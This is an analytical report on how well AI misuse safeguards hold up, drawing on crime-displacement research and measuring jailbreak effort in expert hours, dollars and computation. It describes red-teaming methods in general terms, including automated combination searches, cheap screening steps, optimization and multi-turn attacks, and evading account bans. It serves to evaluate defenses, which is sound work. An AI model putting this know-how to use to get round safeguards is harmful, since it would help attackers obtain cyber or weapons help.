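From 1999, a Dutch rule required burglary-proof doors and windows in new homes. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, the same economists estimate that it cut the annual burglary rate in those homes from 1.1 to 0.8 percent. Burglars also seemed to avoid older homes right beside the new ones, which suggests some diffusion of benefits.

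### Metal detectors and terrorism

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists immobilizers and baggage screening as ways to increase an offender's effort. But hijackers may have a political aim that they can pursue in other ways.

US airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a 1978 study by the economist William Landes, who found far fewer hijackings afterward but did not study other kinds of attack. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to economize on scarce resources much as businesses do, and so to switch to similar attacks when one kind began to require more resources.

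Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether obstacles deter or displace terrorists, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on recent numbers of every kind, and added variables for the introduction of six antiterrorism policies. This shows whether a policy coincided with a change in the attacks it was meant to stop and in other attacks. Hijackings and kidnappings, for example, count as substitutes if one falls as the other rises, and as complements if both fall, perhaps because groups use them in the same campaigns.

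Studies have found both deterrence and displacement. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after metal detectors were introduced, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased. The study measures displacement through changes in the overall mix of attacks and doesn't follow particular groups, so it can't show that the people who would have hijacked a plane carried out the kidnappings.

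Clarke's claim about hijackings is compatible with Enders and Sandler's finding because he judged airport screening by its effect on the crime it targeted. His claim also predates September 11, 2001, when terrorists got past airport screening and hijacked four planes. Counting all attacks can also mislead if the new ones are deadlier. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. In Guerette's terms, that would be malign displacement.

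Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had nevertheless judged metal detectors more successful than stronger embassy security, tougher US laws on terrorism or the US air strike on Libya in an earlier study. Later reviewers agree that the detectors reduced hijackings but are less certain about their effect on terrorism as a whole. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, gives airport screening a "Promising" rating, but only for hijackings. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found that screening may have shifted terrorists toward other attacks. It also found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism policy. Lum (2008) called on officials and researchers to evaluate these programs.

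Part of the difficulty is that the 1993 study had at most 84 quarters of data and only one starting date for the metal detectors. Anything else that changed terrorism in early 1973 could have affected the result. Van Ours and Vollaard could compare cars with and without immobilizers in the same year, but Enders and Sandler had no comparison group of terrorists unaffected by the detectors.

### Applying the evidence to AI misuse

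The crime studies give some reason to expect that modest safeguards will stop many casual misusers, and safeguards can be worthwhile even if some people move elsewhere. The results for expensive cars are less encouraging about profit-seeking professionals, and the results for metal detectors are less encouraging about attackers with a fixed aim. Both groups could do more harm per attack than casual misusers.

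Displacement is probably easier for AI attackers than for the offenders in most of these studies. A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar neighborhood has to learn where to go and how to get away, and a displaced car thief may need a new skill. An AI attacker can switch models in minutes and reuse much of what they know about writing prompts.

Safeguards at a single developer resemble car immobilizers in their first years, when thieves could still find plenty of unprotected cars. The European rule became more effective as owners scrapped old cars. Downloaded AI models don't wear out, so attackers can still turn to them after other models gain safeguards. These models may become less useful to attackers as defenses improve, but that could take years.

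The ten years that immobilizers lasted are a poor guide to how long an AI safeguard will hold. Someone who learns to defeat an immobilizer still has to go to each car and risk stealing it, whereas anyone can copy a published jailbreak. But developers can repair hosted models much faster than carmakers can change cars already on the road.

Displacement is also harder to measure for AI. The Dutch authorities recorded thefts of both protected and unprotected cars, but a developer sees only what happens on its own service. If several developers introduced identity checks at different times and shared their records, researchers could look for increases in fraud attempts at the companies that didn't have checks yet. They would still miss people who moved to downloaded models, so they would also need data on fraud itself.

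Even this would work only for frequent crimes. Suppose that, without safeguards, someone would attempt a mass-casualty biological attack with AI help once every ten years on average, at random times. The chance of a decade without an attempt would be 37 percent if safeguards did nothing and 61 percent if they halved the rate, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that they worked. If safeguards did nothing, the chance of seeing no attempts would fall to 5 percent only after 30 years, and by then developers would have replaced both the models and the safeguards many times.

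## Measuring safeguards in hours of expert work

Developers rarely learn where the people they turn away go next, but they can measure how long a red team takes to get past their safeguards. Published results range from a bypass in ten minutes to thousands of hours without one. The range reflects differences in both the safeguards and the tests.

### How a timed test works

The attackers in these tests are usually specialists. AISI has its own red team, and developers hire security firms or offer rewards to volunteers. Their results depend heavily on what they can see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes giving AISI the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that checks conversations for violations, and immediate notice of how the classifiers labeled each message. A real attacker sees none of this and has to guess why an attempt failed.

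Other testers have less freedom than a real attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 acknowledges that participants in its bounty program couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. The same safeguards would probably last longer under Anthropic's conditions than under OpenAI's.

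The requests have to be ones the model could answer without safeguards. Otherwise, a failed attack might only show that the model wasn't capable enough. Anthropic therefore used tasks that models at the level of its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, such as developing ransomware or exploiting a software flaw.

Testers count the hours until a jailbreak meets some threshold. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a strong universal jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. This excludes jailbreaks that get an answer but damage its quality. OpenAI's private testers first had to get forbidden answers on several examples, and OpenAI then tried the same jailbreaks on long tasks that require the model to act as an agent. A tester who stops at the first stage will report a shorter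 time than one who continues to the second.

AISI counts its experts' time, which may be much less than the total work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team used its own software to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused, until the chatbot gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Someone has to write that software, but it can then run unattended.

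### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known result comes from two AISI tests of biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, while the second required a new universal jailbreak that took over seven hours. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort.

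AISI attributes the progress to several companies adding layers of safeguards, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. That is plausible, but the figure of 40 compares the times for two different tasks. Reusing a jailbreak that somebody else had discovered took ten minutes, while discovering one took seven hours. If nobody had published the first jailbreak, the first test might have taken hours too.

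Each figure also comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. A search that takes three hours on average will take seven or more about one time in ten, and a search that averages 70 hours will take seven or less about as often. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would appear at least 40 times harder by chance only about one time in 40. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

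AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether they came from the same developer, which matters because developers differ greatly. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave some figures in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
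| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

If the two systems in the first row came from different developers, part of the 40-fold increase could reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over time. But Davies thinks the progress is real. He said that six months before the second test, he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours.

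The last row shows that progress was narrow. Developers had built extra monitoring for biological misuse, and a monitor designed for one category does little for the others. Even within a protected category, AISI found that coverage was uneven and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Progress was also much more limited for models that people can download, because users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers.

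More capable models tended to be only slightly harder to attack in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. AISI compared how often the attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The R² was 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The competition didn't measure the time needed for a universal jailbreak, so it is indirect evidence about the safeguards in the table, but it fits Davies's view that safeguards improve mainly when companies put effort into them. A capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands messages that a weaker monitor can't read.

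### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the monitoring measures that AISI credits for the progress. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first large test, a bounty program Anthropic reported in January 2025, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got the model to answer all ten with a single jailbreak, but the prototype classifiers also blocked far too many harmless requests.

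Anthropic revised the classifiers to refuse less and opened a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. These attackers may have been luckier or more skilled than those in the earlier test, or the revision may have made the system easier to break. In any case, 3,000 hours of failed attempts in the earlier test didn't show that attackers would also fail in the next few thousand.

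The totals also average only about 16 hours per participant in the bounty and 11 in the public challenge. Many participants probably began with the same well-known tricks, and repeating a trick that has already failed many times adds little evidence. One specialist who worked for 3,000 hours and learned from each failure would be a harder test.

By 2026, the totals had grown and the tests had moved from chemistry and biology toward cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that the US government, AISI, private organizations and its own teams had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the June launch, without finding a universal jailbreak. The system card gives details of some of this work:

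| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware written |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | One exploit for the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
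| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

Most of the hours in the table come from the public bounty. Anthropic estimated them from about 100,000 attempts, which works out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Bounty participants attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to those on Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs also used Opus 4.8. The smaller efforts by professionals are probably more informative, because they got further in much less time.

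AISI's result shows how much the measured time depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After another two days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak in cybersecurity as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, so this one didn't count. In AISI's earlier biology tests, the model only had to answer questions. By that standard, the jailbreak from the first few hours might have counted if it worked on enough questions. AISI called its results interim and warned that the times weren't comparable with those from its tests of other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

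A search that fails gives only a lower bound on the time needed, and the bound is weaker than the number of hours suggests. Suppose again that every hour has the same chance of success, and that finding a jailbreak takes μ hours on average. The chance of working for T hours without finding one is

e^(−T/μ)

The probability of no success in T hours is 5 percent when the average time to success, μ, is about T/3. So 1,000 hours without success are reasonable evidence against an average below about 330 hours, but they are compatible with an average of 400. Twenty hours without success are compatible with an average of seven, the time AISI needed for its biology jailbreak in 2025. The calculation also favors the defender, because it assumes that every hour of the test was as useful as an hour of a skilled attacker's time.

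### Universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's 2026 models

AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that one for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with many steps. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that OpenAI had supplied those requests, so there was little room to argue that they were harmless. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards as they were before those updates.

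AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model when it published the system card in July 2026, over several rounds. In each round, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks finding software flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

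OpenAI also says that the new safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on its previous models. AISI's results suggest that safeguards that block more activity don't necessarily take longer to break. Most people whose requests are blocked lack an expert red team's patience or methods, so the extra blocking could stop many of them without slowing AISI much.

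AISI's inside knowledge of the safeguards probably helped it a great deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak in either GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000. For Sol, this is compatible with AISI's result, because an automated search without AISI's methods or access can fail against a system that informed experts break in an afternoon.

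These tests don't show that Fable 5's safeguards were many times stronger than Sol's. Anthropic's totals come from many testers under different conditions, and AISI was still working on Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. A fair comparison would give the same team the same access, requests and stopping rule for both models.

How much fast repair helps depends on how long each new jailbreak takes to find. If outsiders could find one in seven hours each time, the 90-day project described earlier would need only about 90 hours of expert work, even if it lost its jailbreak every week. OpenAI hasn't published times for the separate rounds, so the public can't tell whether each fix made the next jailbreak harder to find.

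### Who decides whether a jailbreak counts

Testers and developers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes about 74 hours of work by Trajectory Labs. The testers had to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

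Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and discounted all 11. In one, the model had found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, it had given only help that would be allowed on its own, without being shown the target or the overall goal. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit, and in the four that did, a second, less capable model had supplied the critical parts.

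By Anthropic's count, 74 hours of expert work produced no successful jailbreak. Counting all working exploits, whatever their source, gives four, at about 18 hours each. Anthropic's count better measures whether the classifiers worked as designed, but the second count is closer to what an attacker cares about, provided that Fable 5.1's contribution made a difference. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Giving the second model the same tasks and hours on its own would test that.

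Anthropic at least published enough detail for readers to see the disagreement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by rules they don't publish. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs covering biological and chemical weapons, which bar participants from revealing their findings without permission.

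Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both see the dispute from the testers' side. But their argument applies to any published total of hours. If a program keeps successful jailbreaks confidential and announces long periods without one, the public record will make safeguards look stronger than they are. Companies have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they fix it, but they could still publish the number of successes, the hours each took and the rule for counting them.

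A jailbreak's severity rating can also depend on how much work it takes to find. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that works on many tasks, is easy to turn into an attack and is easy to discover. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist team three weeks to find might not qualify, even though a well-resourced attacker could put in that much work.

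### What expert hours mean for other attackers

AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the one in its second biology test. That is almost certainly right, but AISI doesn't give a figure for novices. The experts' hours also don't include the time they had spent learning beforehand. Davies's team had spent two years attacking models when he gave his talk, and OpenAI notes that its regular testers bring techniques from one launch to the next. A novice would have to acquire some of that knowledge first, and might never succeed. Researchers would have to time novices to estimate how the effort of evading safeguards rises with time for them, as the safety case described earlier requires.

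A novice might instead hire an expert. At $100 an hour, seven hours of work costs $700. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. At the same rate, five eight-hour days would cost $4,000, and a team of five working for a week would cost $20,000, still less than the novice's $30,000. Top experts may charge much more, and a novice planning a biological attack would still have to hire one without arousing suspicion.

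The hours needed to find a jailbreak matter even less once it is public or for sale. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, the company pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks and offers substantial rewards to people who report universal ones.

Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he expected this to continue. The time needed to break an unchanged system should therefore fall as new methods spread. A developer that measured seven hours at launch would have to repeat the test six months later to know whether the figure still held. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

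Some of the new methods replace expert labor with computation. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Using it still takes some skill. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to the Fable 5 safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it did get some answers to single questions. But once someone has such a tool working, another attempt takes mostly computation, which a count of expert hours doesn't include.

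## Measuring safeguards in dollars and computation

Once someone has built an automated attack, running it takes money and computation but little of an expert's time. In the summer of 2026, two research groups published ways to measure what such attacks require. FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker would spend to break four leading models, and Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to break smaller ones.

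### The price of a jailbreak on four models

FAR.AI attacked SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. There are more than 100 million ways to combine them, so a program picked 1,000 combinations at random and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

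In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, a combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on the domain's full set of 72. Another AI model graded the answers, which had to be detailed, relevant and specific enough to help with the harmful task.

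| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

The totals understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many tries. About 77 percent of the expert's combinations worked on Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. For Gemini, it was 46 percent compared with 2 percent. An attacker with the expert's knowledge would usually need only one or two tries to break Grok, so the $58 average better describes an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but doesn't know which attacks tend to work.

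FAR.AI's technical results don't support its claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok in every domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one domain.

The biology result is uncertain because FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of the grader's decisions and found that it had missed a third of the successful biology answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent and wouldn't count as universal. The grader probably misses fewer of the clearest answers, since it passed ten biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding nothing in biology is weaker evidence than finding nothing in cyber, where the grader missed only 11 percent of successful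 answers.

There is also good reason to think that biology safeguards really are stronger. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, pointed out that developers worked on biology first. He added that dangerous questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

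### From an average to an attacker's bill

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's total spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated how much someone would spend before finding the first. This attacker tries combinations in random order, testing each on eight requests. If a combination works on at least half, the attacker continues to 103 requests to confirm it is reliable. With that sample size, a combination that really works on 85 percent of requests has about an 80 percent chance of passing, while one that works on exactly 75 percent has about a 5 percent chance.

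The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × R

where c is the average price of one request, s is the share of combinations that pass the first test, N is the number of combinations, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose a request costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, and 20 out of 1,000 pass both. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 requests per combination, at a cost of $1.75, and tries an average of 50 combinations. That comes to $87.50 if R is 1.

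R rises when the working jailbreaks resemble one another. If n of them are equally reliable and each pair has an overlap of r, measured as the techniques they share divided by all the techniques that either uses, then

R = 1 + (n − 1)r

For ten jailbreaks, R is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if their overlap is one-half, and 10 if they are identical and therefore equivalent to a single jailbreak.

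This correction is questionable in an estimate of an attacker's costs. Someone who tries combinations at random is as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones, so similarity doesn't make the first success more expensive. Similarity matters more after the developer responds, because blocking one shared technique could disable all ten. R is therefore more useful for judging how vulnerable a model would remain after a fix.

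By this formula, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Grok is cheaper to break by either method, but which domain looks weakest depends on the method. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the formula, at $206. This may be because Grok's cyber jailbreaks were more alike than those in its other domains.

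FAR.AI says that prices differ by more than a hundredfold between models, which is true if one compares $58 with $14,200. By the formula, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models in cyber is still at least 69-fold.

These prices include only what the attacker pays the provider for access, not the work of building FAR.AI's software, an expert's salary or the cost of replacing banned accounts. If building similar software took 100 hours at $100 an hour, the extra $10,000 would make the price difference between Grok and Gemini almost irrelevant to someone starting from nothing. FAR.AI therefore recommends using the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a particular attacker would pay. Even the comparison depends partly on the provider's prices, because a developer that doubled its charges would double the measured cost of a jailbreak without improving its safeguards.

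### What the $14,200 bound means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol. Setting W to zero in the formula would make the price infinite, so FAR.AI used 3. The reasoning is the same as for hours of failed testing: 1,000 independent failures give 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average. At a total price of $14,200, that is about $43 per combination.

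The bound depends on a jailbreak existing among the combinations that FAR.AI's software can produce. If none exists, an attacker could run the software forever without finding one. But 1,000 failures can't rule out a large number of working combinations. A success rate of 0.3 percent across 100 million combinations would mean that about 300,000 work.

The $14,200 that FAR.AI describes as the least an attacker would have to spend is a lower bound on average spending, so some lucky attackers will spend less. At a success rate of 0.3 percent, someone who spent a tenth as much, $1,420, would have nearly a 10 percent chance of finding a jailbreak. If 20 people each spent that amount, at least one would probably succeed.

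FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound wherever it found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the bound can't show which of those systems is hardest to break. It also doesn't apply to other ways of searching for jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, but AISI broke the model in six hours, which would cost $600 at $100 an hour. OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but an expert could plausibly still break them for far less than $14,200.

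Even if the $14,200 figure is accurate, it is less than half of a novice's $30,000 budget. The skill needed to build and run such a search is more likely to protect the strongest models from novices than the access charges are.

### Counting computation

Attack success rates can hide large differences in effort. If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, the success rate after ten attempts is 100 percent for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues address this by counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. Processing text takes roughly two operations per model parameter per token, where parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes and generates. The count includes operations by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and a separate model that judges the answers.

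They then plot a "risk-compute curve". The horizontal axis shows the average computation used per harmful request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far. A steep rise means the attack needs little computation to break the model. They summarize each curve by the amount of computation the attack needs to reach 50 percent success.

Their results for the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show why this is useful. This version had not yet had any safety training, and all three of the attacks they tried reached 100 percent success on it within ten queries:

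| Attack | Success within ten queries | Trillions of operations to reach 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| A second model rewrites the request after each failure | 100% | 11.2 |
| Step-by-step optimization using the target's internal calculations | 100% | 59.3 |

The third attack needs more than six times as much computation as the first for the same result. A developer that tested only the third would greatly overestimate the computation needed to break the model, because attackers can choose the least demanding method that works.

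Making a model bigger increased the computation needed for some attacks much more than for others. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, another open model, it rose twentyfold for the optimization attack but less than threefold for templates. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from size alone. The largest version has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each query takes about 15 times as much computation even if its safeguards are no better.

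Safety training could also increase the computation needed for one attack while reducing it for another. Breaking a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training using templates took 24.5 trillion operations, slightly more than the 21.2 trillion for the original. But the optimization attack never reached 50 percent success against the original within ten queries, while it reached that rate against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the extra training covered attacks written in ordinary language but not the strange text that optimization produces.

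None of these costs would deter even a poor attacker. The optimization attack took three to ten hours on a single chip to process 200 requests. If the chip rents for $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents per request. The measurements are still useful for comparing attacks and models.

The study covers only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading hosted models and don't have separate classifiers around them. It also stops every attack after ten queries and lists the computation needed as infinite if the attack hasn't reached 50 percent success by then. One such attack had succeeded on 42 percent of requests, so a few more queries might have been enough. Developers of hosted models generally don't publish their models' sizes, which makes it hard for outsiders to apply the method to those models.

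The two groups also look at different costs. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that many people can reuse, while Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the cost of getting an answer to a request, which an attacker incurs every time. An attacker with hundreds of questions might spend more on finding a reusable jailbreak to avoid the repeated cost.

### Attacks that respond to refusals

FAR.AI set the content of each attack in advance, including any follow-up messages. It left out adaptive attacks, which change based on the model's responses. Gleave said these can be much more powerful but also require more paid access. Running them across the whole test would have been too expensive, though an attacker with only a few requests could afford them.

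A test by Cisco suggests that leaving out longer conversations could affect how models rank. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 hosted models from five companies with single prompts and with longer conversations, in which the attacker could react to refusals. In conversations, attackers' success rates against Anthropic's Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 percent, and their success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent to 73 percent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8 percent.

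Cisco tested older models than FAR.AI did and measured how often attacks succeeded without estimating their cost. The results are still a reason to doubt that a model's rank against fixed attacks will match its rank against a person who keeps trying. There is some evidence of the same weakness in newer systems. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

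A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cisco found that adaptive attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88 percent of the time with reasoning off, the default setting, and about half as often with it on. FAR.AI ran most of its tests at high reasoning levels, which usually make models harder to break. If a provider lets users choose a lower level, attackers may spend less than FAR.AI estimated.

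Adaptive automated attacks have beaten strong classifiers cheaply, but they needed a very large number of queries, which a developer can detect. How much detection adds to the cost of such an attack depends on how the developer responds. Suppose an attack takes 100,000 queries and the developer bans each account after 1,000, so the attacker needs 100 accounts. If accounts cost $1 each, the bans add $100 to the cost of the attack, but if each account instead requires a $50 deposit that the attacker forfeits, they add $5,000.

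Gleave favors a minimum deposit for this reason, and because it doesn't require honest customers to prove who they are. He thinks bans are currently weak, since resellers make new accounts easy to get. For example, Anthropic has blocked accounts based in China, but he said everyone he knows there has one.

### How automation lowers the price

FAR.AI's calculations also show how much an attacker can save by first testing each combination on a few requests. Without the initial test on eight requests, an attacker would have to run every combination on all 103. The table gives the median estimated price across the five domains for initial tests of different sizes.

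| Requests in the initial test | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

The attacks and safeguards are the same in every row. A short initial test cuts the price by more than 80 percent because the attacker stops spending money on combinations that clearly don't work. A longer test wastes money. This kind of saving requires no new discovery about the model, and once someone has written the method into a program, everyone who uses the program benefits.

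FAR.AI's cost estimate includes 103 requests to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, but a real attacker could save more by skipping most of them. Someone with 20 questions could try the jailbreak on those and switch to another if it stopped working. The attacker also doesn't need a jailbreak that covers a whole domain. Gleave thinks people may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since a narrow one that unlocks a crucial step in making a weapon could be very valuable.

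The dollar cost of a jailbreak also falls when access to the model gets cheaper. In FAR.AI's formula, this cost is proportional to the price of a request, so if competition halves the price of a model, it halves the cost of searching for jailbreaks. If prices kept falling, developers would have to keep improving their safeguards to hold the dollar cost steady.

Automation hasn't replaced experts, however. Gleave's impression is that people are still better than automated search at noticing which attacks will work on many kinds of request, while a program often settles on something that happened to work in one case. The 77 percent success rate of the expert's combinations against Grok supports this, although the program in that test chose at random, and one that learned from its failures would be a fairer comparison.

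### When another model is cheaper to break

If Grok and Sol were equally useful for a cyberattack, a criminal whom Sol refused would have little reason to spend over $14,200 breaking it when breaking Grok costs about $200. OpenAI's better safeguards would then prevent almost no attacks.

The safeguards prevent more if Sol is more useful than the weaker model. Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000 and has a 30 percent chance of success with Sol but a 20 percent chance with the weaker model. The expected gain is $15,000 with Sol and $10,000 without it, so the criminal would pay at most $5,000 extra to use Sol. A jailbreak price of $14,200 would therefore make the criminal settle for the weaker model, which cuts the expected gain by a third. Raising the price to $100,000 would not reduce the gain any further.

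A price alone doesn't show how much a safeguard accomplishes. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks uses the score for capability gain to limit the overall rating, so a jailbreak that adds no capability can't rate highly just because it is cheap.

Getting past the safeguards may also make a model's answers less accurate. Gleave described an experiment at ETH Zurich in which researchers trained models to refuse math questions and then jailbroke them. The models' accuracy fell by up to 92 percent. If that were typical, useful help would cost an attacker much more than a jailbreak does. But more recent research at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models, and Gleave doesn't think developers should count on jailbreaks making answers worse. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers in its own test were accurate.

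FAR.AI wants to close the price gap by bringing the weakest models up to a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds FAR.AI tested can reliably get it to give practical help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. FAR.AI chose this requirement because developers can satisfy it with publicly described defenses that their competitors already use, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and screening requests and answers separately. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard.

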